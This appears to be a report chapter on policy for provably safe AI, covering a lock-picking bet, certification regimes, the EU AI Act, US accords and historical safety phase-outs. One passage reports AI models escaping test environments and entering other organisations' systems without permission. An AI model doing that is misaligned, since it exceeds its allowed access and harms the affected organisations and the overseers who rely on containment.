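### The bet on an unpickable lock

In 2024, Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet against projects including a provably unpickable lock, which he called "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". Building the lock requires a world model of moving metal parts, a specification of what counts as picking, and a proof that connects them. People can then test the result by trying to open it. He predicted that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail in design, in manufacture or when someone picked the lock.

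Omohundro declined to bet, explaining that he was arguing these projects should happen, and not that they would. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000 on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design for a mechanical lock, if the proof does not cover mechanical picking, or if manufacturers have made fewer than three consistent copies.
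- If such a lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick it. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds.
- The design must allow at least 1,000 different secure keys, and the lockpickers may study it in advance.
- If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or nobody makes a credible attempt to pick one, each gives half his stake to charity. The team behind the website LessWrong settles disputes.

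At these odds, Goldhaber would break even on average with about a 9% (1 in 11) chance of winning. By April 2025, he had put his chances below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project combining software and physical engineering to start within six months, and none had. He was unsure how far AI might speed up the work, so he did not concede.

The participants saw early on that the specification would be hard to write. One asked whether an electronic key that senses pressure and adjusts its shape would count as a pick. Another thought defining "picking" was a large part of the challenge, so the bettors should not try to settle the definition in advance.

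An "unpickable" lock designed by the engineer Shane Wighton appeared in 2026, but without a formal proof. *The Unpickable Lock* (Vedhathiri, 2026) describes how turning the key moves the mechanism behind a barrier, out of reach of tools. Omohundro had suggested a similar principle in 2024, separating the part that reads the key from the part that checks it. Someone beat Wighton's lock within weeks, according to Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026). One reader there argued that any lock must respond to a key in a way that a sensitive enough instrument could detect. Another replied that unpickable locks do exist if one limits the effort allowed. A proof would have to state such a limit.

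As of early December 2026, the bet has less than four weeks to run and there is no sign of a verified design, so Hatfield-Dodds is very likely to win. He would win because nobody built the lock, one of the outcomes he had predicted. That supports his doubts about how quickly anyone would take on such projects, but it doesn't show whether a determined team could have succeeded.

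## What rules could bring certified systems into use?

Companies seldom pay for a proof unless a regulator, a customer or a court gives them a reason to. Governments can give them one through approval before sale, licences, technical standards, their own purchasing, or liability law. These mechanisms differ in who must produce the evidence, who judges it, and what happens when it is missing.

### Approval before sale

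Tegmark and Omohundro want AI policy to resemble the rules for new drugs. In the United States, a drug company goes through these steps:

1. It tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to begin human trials.
2. It runs the trials, normally in three phases of increasing size.
3. It submits the results to the FDA, whose reviewers decide whether the drug works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks.
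4. After approval, it may sell the drug for the approved uses and must keep reporting side effects.

A drug company has the burden of proof throughout the approval process, so a drug with inconclusive evidence stays off the market. Under a similar rule for AI, society would agree on safety standards, and the developer of a potentially harmful system would have to prove to a regulator that the system meets them. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave enforcement to the hardware, which would run only systems proven to meet the standards.

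FDA reviewers judge statistics from trials they cannot repeat, but an AI regulator could check a safety proof itself by running the proof checker. The AI regulator's staff would then spend their time on the specification and the world model. For the braking controller described earlier, they would ask whether the car brakes as well as the proof assumes on the roads where people will drive it.

The comparison with drugs is weaker for general-purpose AI. A drug is a fixed molecule with a short list of approved uses, whereas developers update their models often and customers keep finding new uses for them. An approval would need to state which changes require a new proof.

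### Licences above a threshold

The *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023), submitted to a US Senate forum, proposes licensing only the riskier systems, namely highly capable general-purpose AI and narrow AI in high-risk settings such as critical infrastructure. Independent auditors would examine a developer's safety and security procedures before training, and the finished system before deployment. The developer would have to prove that the system was suitable, and the licence could restrict publication of its trained parameters. Tegmark would refuse licences for AI that far exceeds human ability at almost everything, at least until reliable controls exist.

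Tegmark used "proof" here in the ordinary legal sense, so audits and risk assessments could satisfy his proposal without machine-checkable mathematics. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise put the burden of proof on developers whose systems exceed some threshold of risk or capability, but they argue that tests alone cannot meet it. They also describe deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

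Choosing the threshold is difficult. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained at the threshold with an eighth of the computation, and the presumption would not apply.

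### Standards that give a presumption of compliance

EU product law avoids writing technical details into legislation. It works as follows:

1. The law sets a broad requirement, for example that a system must be robust enough for its purpose.
2. The European Commission asks standards bodies to work out the details.
3. The Commission assesses the finished standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
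4. Authorities then presume that a product which follows the standard meets the requirement.

A standard for provable safety could name the property to prove, the world model to use and the proof checkers that authorities accept. A company could ignore the standard, but it would then have to show compliance some other way. Experts could revise the standard without a new act of parliament. That matters because regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and laws written before the risks are clear may achieve little, as Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a June 2026 essay.

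### Purchasing, liability and insurance

A government can also require proofs for the systems it buys. The purchasing agency writes the specification into its tender, bidders supply proof certificates, and the agency checks them before it signs a contract. Private buyers can still choose systems without proofs.

In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense published the "Orange Book", which set out classes of security for computer systems. The top class, A1, required a formally specified and verified design. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the decade building a system for that class, then cancelled it in 1990 because it expected too few customers. A government that wants verified products therefore has to buy enough of them to cover the cost of the proofs, or persuade others to buy them too.

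Liability law lets victims sue a developer after an accident, and the prospect of paying damages gives other developers a reason to be careful. In his statement, Tegmark asked for developers of advanced general-purpose AI to be liable in this way. Under an EU directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and victims must show that a defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court must presume the product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. If a law made proof certificates compulsory, a missing certificate could therefore make a victim's case much easier to prove.

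Insurance can turn this risk into a yearly price. If a proof cuts the annual chance of a €50 million claim from 1% to 0.2%, the expected annual loss falls from €500,000 to €100,000, so an insurer could offer a discount of up to €400,000. But an uninsured developer with only €10 million would go bankrupt before paying the full claim, so the proof reduces its own expected loss by just €80,000. Liability gives such a company too little reason to pay for the proof unless the law also requires it to carry enough insurance. Insurers would also struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened.

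### How a proof replaces tests in an aircraft

Aviation regulators already accept proofs in place of some tests. The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way to show that software meets the safety regulations. The manufacturer first assesses how badly a software failure could affect the aircraft, which determines how much evidence it must produce.

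| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition, shown to affect its decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | The main requirements, with no measure of code coverage |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

The manufacturer agrees a plan with the FAA, writes requirements, traces the code back to them and tests it. For Level A, suppose a simplified program should release the thrust reversers if the throttle is at idle and either the aircraft's weight is on its wheels or the wheels are spinning. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for full coverage:

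| Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Throttle at idle | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |

For each condition, two tests differ only in that condition and give different answers. With 20 conditions, this method needs as few as 21 tests, while testing every combination would take about a million.

Suppose the programmer wrote "either but not both" where the requirement is "either". The faulty program would pass all four tests, but it would keep the reversers locked in a normal landing, when the aircraft's weight is on its wheels and the wheels are spinning. A good tester would probably try a normal landing, but the coverage rule does not require it. Trying to prove that the code matches the requirement would expose the mistake, because the proof would fail.

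DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, sets out how a manufacturer can use such a proof:

1. The manufacturer states in its plan which objectives it will meet by proof.
2. It writes the requirements in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, and reviewers check that they match the original requirements.
3. It shows that the method is sound, meaning that the method never reports a property as true when it may be false, and it justifies every assumption.
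4. It shows that the proof tool is reliable enough for this use.
5. It proves the property and shows that the result also holds for the compiled program.
6. It still runs some tests on the real hardware, because the proof relies on a model of that hardware.

If a manufacturer uses proofs instead of the tests that would have measured coverage, it must show that its requirements are complete, that each has been fully verified, and that the code contains no unintended flows of data or parts that serve no requirement. A rule like this would catch the program described earlier that "sorted" a hospital's waiting list by removing every patient from it, provided that reviewers noticed the missing requirement. Before DO-333 existed, Airbus used proofs instead of some unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, in software for the A380.

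The FAA doesn't publish what this work costs. Industry estimates range from about a quarter more than the cost of ordinary development to more than double it, and many come from consultants who sell help with certification. Much of the cost is labour. At Level A, for example, someone other than the author must verify the work for 30 of the 71 objectives. AI can now do much of the proving, but the manufacturer still pays people to review requirements, justify assumptions and answer the regulator's questions.

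Certification also depends on the requirements being right. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The software broadly did what its designers had specified, so a proof that it met that specification would not have prevented the crashes.

DO-178C is hard to apply to neural networks because nobody can trace an individual parameter to a requirement. In 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE began work on guidance for machine learning in aviation.

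### What European law requires

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect it from theft. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025 or by another adequate means.

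The Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, technical records, human oversight, and suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must set measures and probability thresholds in advance and test the systems against them. They usually assess their own compliance without an outside body.

The Act does not require formal proof. A developer could include a proof in its evidence, and a proven limit on the probability of failure would fit the rule about thresholds well. But the Act does not offer faster approval or lighter duties in return.

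The timetable shows how long even a law without that requirement can take.

| Date | Step | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | – |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests technical standards, due in April 2025 | 2 years 1 month |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices apply | 3 years 9 months |
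| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 4 years 3 months |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 5 years 3 months |
| December 2027 | Duties for most high-risk uses apply, under a postponement the Commission proposed in November 2025 | 6 years 7 months |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply, under the same postponement | 7 years 3 months |

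Late standards were a main reason for the postponement. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline, and the first major draft, on quality management, went to public consultation that October. The two bodies then adopted emergency measures to try to make the main standards available by the end of 2026. Companies that follow a finished standard are not presumed to comply until the Commission publishes the standard's reference.

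Aviation was no faster. Work on the software standard DO-178C and its supplements began in 2005, and the FAA recognised them in 2013, even though the industry already had an earlier version of the standard and decades of experience with it. A standard for provably safe AI would have less earlier work and experience to build on.

### American promises and proposals

In the United States, federal AI legislation has largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, as Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports. For now, the main national commitments are voluntary. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX have signed up to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six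 AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The September 2026 accord had no dates. In December the companies agreed to set up the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by the end of the year. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold their first board reviews by then. But according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the auditors have no deadline for finishing an audit. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but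 it creates no legal duties.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He outlined legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the general pace of development. One limit on self-improvement would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) as saying that compliance should not shield companies from liability, and that states should remain free to set stricter rules in most areas.

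A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress was weaker. After Politico published it in October, The Next Web reported that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, however, supports giving the government power to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. An imminent risk is much harder to show than a significant one, particularly for a model that nobody has released yet.

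The accord, Amodei's five principles and the reported terms of the bill all rely on evaluators. Neither the accord nor the principles require formal proof, and the bill's reported terms do not mention it. A company could use proofs to meet some of its promises, but none of the three would give it an advantage over a company that relied on tests.

### The missing specification

Regulators cannot certify a system until they have a specification to certify it against. Dalrymple and colleagues say society should ideally choose acceptable levels of risk by collective deliberation. Neither they nor Tegmark and Omohundro supply a specification for a general-purpose chatbot, and one seems unlikely soon, given the disputes described in the previous section.

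They could start with something narrower. Under the accord, companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. That provision followed several incidents, including four in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. A standard could require proof that no program in a test environment can connect to an address outside an approved list. Engineers can state that property exactly, and it belongs to the most modest level of provable safety, so the developer would not have to verify the model.

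The proof would have to cover the settings in use, because correct software does not help if someone puts the wrong address on the list. It would also assume that no other route exists, such as an approved service that forwards messages. Even so, an inspector could check this requirement today, unlike "does not harm society".

### Who would check the evidence?

Proof certificates reduce the number of people needed to check the logic, but not the number needed to judge what the proof covers. The AI-written proofs about Signal rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. If a specialist could carefully review 100 lines an hour, one reading would take 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. That is longer than the government's early access to certain models under a June 2026 executive order. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains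 that this access lasts up to 30 days before the developer can release the model to other trusted partners. A rejected draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. A larger team could divide the reading, but each member would need to understand both formal methods and the risks of AI.

Such people are scarce. Britain had 524 companies selling AI assurance in 2024, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy, but independent assessors were a relatively small part of the market, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Assurance also includes work such as checking records and testing for bias, so most of these companies do not need experts in machine-checked proof.

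A rule may have little effect if assessors can't keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed US framework in which a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would evaluate models before release. The agency could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The institute suggested that a government team could assess the roughly five leading laboratories faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* supports part of that argument, saying that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no private company can replicate. A government team would be far less practical if the rules covered every business that uses AI in a risky way.

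### Capture of the regulator

Another problem with private auditors is that the companies they judge also pay them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors under the accord. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careful auditors need rules to stop careless competitors from undercutting them. Both articles are by people in the auditing business who would benefit from stricter entry rules, but companies that choose their own auditors do have reason to prefer lenient ones.

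Public agencies can also become too close to the industries they regulate. The FAA delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. In the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA charged drug companies about $4.3 million to review each application with clinical data. Such fees can pay for enough experts, but they also make an agency partly dependent on the companies it regulates. Tegmark and Omohundro warned that regulatory capture could defeat any amount of technical safety work.

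AI companies are already helping to shape their own rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, partly because Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public. A company in that position may gain from rules that its rivals would struggle to meet. Such rules could still be right, but this conflict of interest is a good reason for someone else to write them.

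Machine-checked proofs would remove one opportunity for favouritism, because an inspector can't make a checker accept an invalid proof. Lobbyists would concentrate on the specification instead. They could weaken a requirement by changing a definition in thousands of lines of mathematics, where few members of the public would notice. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that written specifications make public oversight easier because outsiders can examine them, but some of those outsiders would need the skill, time and money to do so.

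### Do costs fall with reuse?

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that provable safety could be very expensive. They compared the cost with a world economy of $105 trillion in 2023 and asked whether human survival was worth $1 trillion or even $50 trillion. That argument might persuade a government that believes the danger is real, but it gives a company little reason to pay if its competitors would not have to.

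Dalrymple and colleagues have a better answer for companies. Specifications and verification tools could serve many systems once someone has built them, so checking each new system should become much cheaper. A thorough set of tests, in contrast, costs money again for every new system. They worry that a high "safety tax", their term for the extra cost of making AI safe, tempts developers to cut corners.

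In its simplest form, the claim is that the average cost per system is F/N + m, where F is the cost of building the specifications and tools, N is the number of systems that use them, and m is the cost of verifying one more system. If F is £50 million and m is £100,000, the average falls from £5.1 million with ten systems to £150,000 with 1,000. But if each system also needs its own £5 million world model, the average falls only from £10.1 million to £5.15 million.

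Experience with software supports the optimistic case, because developers can reuse processor descriptions and proof checkers. AI is also reducing the cost of verification. One agent mentioned earlier cost $3.50 per verification task solved, compared with about $23 for its predecessor.

Experience in aviation gives reason for more caution. Since 2004, the FAA has let suppliers reuse accepted evidence for a software component across aircraft. Each manufacturer must still show that the component suits its aircraft and that the original assumptions hold there. Decades of shared standards and tools have not made Level A certification cheap. AI systems that act in the physical world would need the same kind of local checking, and a world model of one country's power grid would need substantial changes before anyone could use it for another's.

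Dalrymple and colleagues also overstate the contrast with testing, since developers can rerun an automated test suite on a new model with little effort. Proofs still have an advantage where one specification applies unchanged to many products, as with rules about network access or memory errors. A chatbot maker whose specification changes with every new use would benefit much less.

Reuse also doesn't settle who pays F. In the first example, one company spends £50 million building the specifications and tools by itself, and its competitors can then verify their systems for £100,000 each, so every company has a reason to wait for another to go first. A government could pay for the shared work, as ARIA is doing with its open tools, or require all developers to contribute. If it does neither, nobody may pay for the first specification, and the cost would then never fall.

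## How have other industries retired unsafe equipment?

Requiring new AI systems to be certified would not by itself remove the old ones. Governments have faced the same problem with ships, railways, medical devices, refrigerants, cars and encryption. The completed phase-outs took eight to 25 years from the first binding rule. Most of that time was spent building and checking replacements and waiting for old equipment to wear out.

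### Single-hull oil tankers

In March 1989 the single-hulled tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. One layer of steel separated its oil from the sea. A double hull adds a second layer with a gap between the two, and many accidents breach only the outer one. In 2009 the double-hulled SKS Satilla hit a submerged oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico and spilled no oil, according to NOAA's *A Final Farewell to Oil Tankers with Single Hulls* (2014).

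The US Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska. The law required new tankers to have double hulls and existing single-hull vessels to leave US waters in stages between 1995 and 2015. *Maritime Industry* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, says the oldest and largest vessels would generally go first. It also says that ten years after the law passed, nobody knew how many US-built vessels it covered.

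The exemptions were generous. According to Transport Canada, owners had until January 1994 to take delivery of single-hull tankers they had already ordered. The main cut-off for large tankers was 2010, but those with a double bottom or double sides had until 2015, as did tankers that unloaded at offshore ports. The National Academies pointed out that owners did not have to strengthen a ship before its retirement date. Owners could also move a ship barred from US waters to routes between other countries.

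The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted its own rule in 1992. Owners had to convert or retire existing tankers at a set age of up to 30 years. According to IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers*, the schedule was slow because shipyards had limited capacity and converting the whole fleet at once would have immensely disrupted world trade. Shipyards could deliver single-hull tankers until 1996, so the last of them could have sailed until 2026.

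Two more accidents shortened the schedule. The Erika broke up off France in December 1999, and in April 2001 the IMO set 2015 as the final year for most single-hull tankers. The Prestige sank off Spain in November 2002. A year later the IMO brought the final year forward to 2010, and the date for the oldest category from 2007 to 2005, according to Marine Link's *IMO Adopts Accelerated Single-Hull Tanker Phase-Out* (2003). Tankers that passed a detailed inspection could get a few more years. *The Development of the MARPOL and EU Regulations* describes how the EU had already adopted the faster schedule and pressed the IMO to match it.

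The main cost was new ships. According to Marine Link, Japan's transport ministry forecast that an earlier version of the speed-up might create extra demand for 80 million tons of tanker capacity around 2008 or 2010. That is about 270 of the largest crude carriers, at 300,000 tons each. The ministry also expected freight rates to rise in the meantime.

The US phase-out of single-hull oil tankers ended on schedule in January 2015, by which time most tankers calling at US ports had had double hulls for years. According to The Maritime Executive's *A Final Farewell to Single Hull Oil Tankers*, the single-hull Athos I struck a submerged anchor near Philadelphia in 2004 and spilled more than 263,000 gallons of oil. The phase-out schedule still allowed the ship to operate at the time.

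### Automatic braking on US railways

On 12 September 2008, a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been texting. Within five weeks, the United States enacted a law requiring positive train control, which automatically stops a train that is about to pass a red signal or is going too fast. Accident investigators had wanted such a system for decades and said it could have prevented numerous fatal crashes, according to Insurance Journal's *Administration Says Railroads Have Met Safety Technology Deadline* (2020).

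The law set a deadline of 31 December 2015 for main lines that carried passengers or the most toxic chemicals, and exempted well over half of the national network. AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines* counts only 41 railways that had to comply, including seven large freight companies, Amtrak and 28 commuter lines.

Even so, the railways missed the deadline. They had to survey their tracks, equip locomotives and signals, and build a radio network. Each company's locomotives also had to work with the equipment on other companies' tracks, and nobody sold a finished system that could do all this. Construction of radio masts stopped for about a year while regulators worked out how to protect historic and tribal sites.

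In autumn 2015, several large railways warned that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals rather than break the law. Congress gave them until the end of 2018, with up to two more years for those that could show progress. To grant the extra time, the U.S. Department of Transportation required Amtrak and the large freight companies, for example, to have the system running or in approved trials on most of the relevant territories or route miles. Each railway also had to submit a new schedule ending by 31 December 2020.

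The regulator published each railway's progress every quarter. By March 2019 the system was working on almost 48,050 of nearly 58,000 miles, METRO Magazine reported. By September 2020 only about 223 miles remained, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (2020). On 29 December, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system covered all 57,536 required miles.

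Three people died during the delay, in December 2017, when a passenger train in Washington state entered a bend at more than twice the speed limit on a line where the new system was not yet working. The system was also very expensive for the number of lives it was likely to save. In 2010, after Congress had made it compulsory, the regulator estimated its cost over 20 years at up to $13.2 billion and its safety benefits at up to $674 million, about a twentieth as much.

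### Older medical devices in the EU

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women until inspectors stopped it in 2010. The scandal helped bring about the EU's Medical Device Regulation of April 2017, which requires stronger clinical evidence and closer supervision of manufacturers. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent assessor that a national government has authorised.

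The regulation contained a legacy clause, a rule that exempts products already on the market or gives them longer to comply. The new requirements were to apply from May 2020, but manufacturers could keep selling many devices certified under the old rules until May 2024. The EU postponed the start date to May 2021 because of the Covid-19 pandemic.

The notified bodies then became the bottleneck. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. Without more time, hospitals would have lost access to many devices, safe or not, because their certification was unfinished. In March 2023 the EU extended the legacy period to the end of 2027 for most of the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the others.

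To get the extension, a manufacturer had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by that September. The device still had to meet the old rules and pose no unacceptable risk, and its maker could not significantly change its design or purpose. As with US railways, only companies that had started the work could get more time.

The regulation controls sales, so hospitals can keep using equipment they already own and patients can keep their implants. Manufacturers pay for the new studies and assessments, and some have withdrawn products that sell in small numbers. Doctors who treat children's heart defects, for instance, warned of shortages of specialised catheters. A tougher safety rule can therefore harm patients if manufacturers withdraw an old device before a replacement is certified.

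### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, and chemists already suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were destroying it. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

The first version of the Montreal Protocol only required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. In 1990 members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to January 1996. They could tighten the schedule because substitutes were arriving faster than expected. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had announced in 1988 that it would stop producing them. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund financed by richer countries has spent billions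 of dollars helping them comply.

The Montreal Protocol limits each country's "consumption" of CFCs and other ozone-depleting chemicals. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tons, imports 20 and exports 50 has a consumption of 70 tons. This figure doesn't depend on where people use the chemicals, so governments did not have to track down every refrigerator. Owners could keep their old refrigerators and refill them with recycled CFCs. Members also allowed some new production for essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

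The Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave countries a reason to join. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. They also agreed to restrict imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that stayed out would therefore lose many of its suppliers and customers unless it showed that it obeyed the same limits. Every member of the UN eventually joined.

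Atmospheric measurements also made cheating hard to hide, though exposing it could take years. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell again soon afterwards.

### Setting a limit before the technology exists

The US Clean Air Act of December 1970 required car makers to cut emissions by more than they yet knew how to. New cars from the 1975 model year had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than 1970 models, and a 90% cut in nitrogen oxides was due in the 1976 model year. The political pressure for the law came from years of urban smog rather than a single accident.

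Congress set limits on car pollution and let manufacturers choose the technology to meet them. A company could not sell a model until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had certified it, and could be fined up to $10,000 for each car sold illegally. The EPA could postpone a limit for one year if the technology was unavailable and the companies had tried in good faith to develop it.

The companies asked for that extra year, and the EPA refused. In February 1973 a federal court ordered it to reconsider. The court reasoned that wrongly refusing a delay could stop much of the industry from selling cars, which would do more harm than wrongly granting one. The EPA then granted the delay but set interim limits strict enough that most 1975 models needed a catalytic converter, a device that turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Honda had built an engine that met the original 1975 limits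 without a converter, which made it hard to argue that the limits were impossible to meet.

After more delays, new cars had to meet the original limit for unburned fuel in 1980 and the original limit for carbon monoxide in 1981. Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit in 1977, and the original limit took effect only from the 1994 model year. Older cars stayed on the road under the rules that applied when they were built. Lead ruins catalytic converters, so the government also required filling stations to sell unleaded petrol, but leaded petrol remained legal for road vehicles until 1996.

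The EPA later estimated that the whole Clean Air Act cost about $0.5 trillion between 1970 and 1990, in 1990 dollars, and brought benefits of about $22 trillion. These totals include factories and power stations as well as cars.

The law sped up the use of catalytic converters, which could encourage supporters of provably safe AI, but the car makers had two advantages. Engineers had already built early converters, so the remaining work was mainly to make them durable and affordable. The target was also easy to measure, because a technician could run a car through a standard test and read off the grams of pollution per mile. AI developers would have no such target if a law required a general-purpose system to be "provably harmless", because nobody can yet state that requirement mathematically. A deadline could speed up the search for proofs, but companies under pressure to meet it might choose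 a specification that is easy to satisfy.

A narrower requirement would be more like the limit on exhaust. If a law gave developers three years to meet the network connection rule suggested earlier, they would know exactly what they had to achieve, even if their current software could not do it.

### Vulnerable cryptography

Encryption is the closest of the six cases to AI, because much of the replacement is software. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods that protect most internet traffic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore published three replacement standards in August 2024. In October 2026, NIST's report *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the timetable for retiring the old methods.

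NIST will deprecate quantum-vulnerable cryptography after 2030, meaning organisations may still use it at their own risk. It will disallow these methods under its standards after 2035. The five years in between are for lower-risk systems and older technology, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*. NIST's November 2024 draft had the same dates (slides by Regenscheid, 2026).

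An executive order of June 2026 set earlier dates for the most important civilian federal systems. They must switch to the new methods for key establishment, in which two computers agree on a secret key, by the end of 2030. They have another year for digital signatures, which confirm who sent a message or wrote a program. Key establishment is more urgent because a spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later. Coker (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* that NIST warned the dates "leave little margin".

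*The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* explains that the order does not cover national security systems. A separate National Security Agency rule requires new purchases for these systems to use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. This stops the number of outdated systems from growing while owners replace those they have.

Even with a standard in place, NIST estimates that the switch could take 10 to 20 years. Signatures under one new standard take up 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for a common older method, which can be a problem for small devices with little memory. Many organisations also don't know where they use the old methods. EconoTimes cites an October 2026 audit that found none of 24 federal agencies had fully carried out three basic preparations. The agencies had gaps in their inventories, expertise, testing plans and funding. In 2024 the White House estimated that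 the federal switch would cost about $7.1 billion through 2035, excluding national security systems.

While testing unreleased AI models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some widely used cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the two companies moved the target for their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems (Anthropic, 2026). They said there was no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they and six other companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, had backed the US government's call for everyone to move faster.

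It is too early to know whether Anthropic and OpenAI will meet their new target. If they do, it will be because each company controls most of its own software and can update it centrally. The National Security Agency advises other organisations to decide what to do about equipment that nobody can update, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

The new encryption standards may need replacing too. Otto also reports that Anthropic has published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind two of them. The research offers no practical way to break them, but Anthropic is somewhat less confident in their long-term security. Security officials therefore want organisations to build systems whose encryption is easy to change again. An AI regulator would need the same flexibility, since someone could find a mistake in a world model or specification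 after many companies had used it to certify systems.

### The durations compared

The table counts from the adoption of each rule or goal. Where governments later changed the schedule, it also gives the earlier date.

| Phase-out | Rule or goal adopted | Earlier date for completion | Actual or planned end | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, industrial countries | September 1987 | 2000 | January 1996 | 8 years 3 months |
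| CFCs, developing countries | September 1987 | – | January 2010 | 22 years 3 months |
| US car exhaust: carbon monoxide and unburned fuel | December 1970 | 1975 models | 1981 models | About 10 years |
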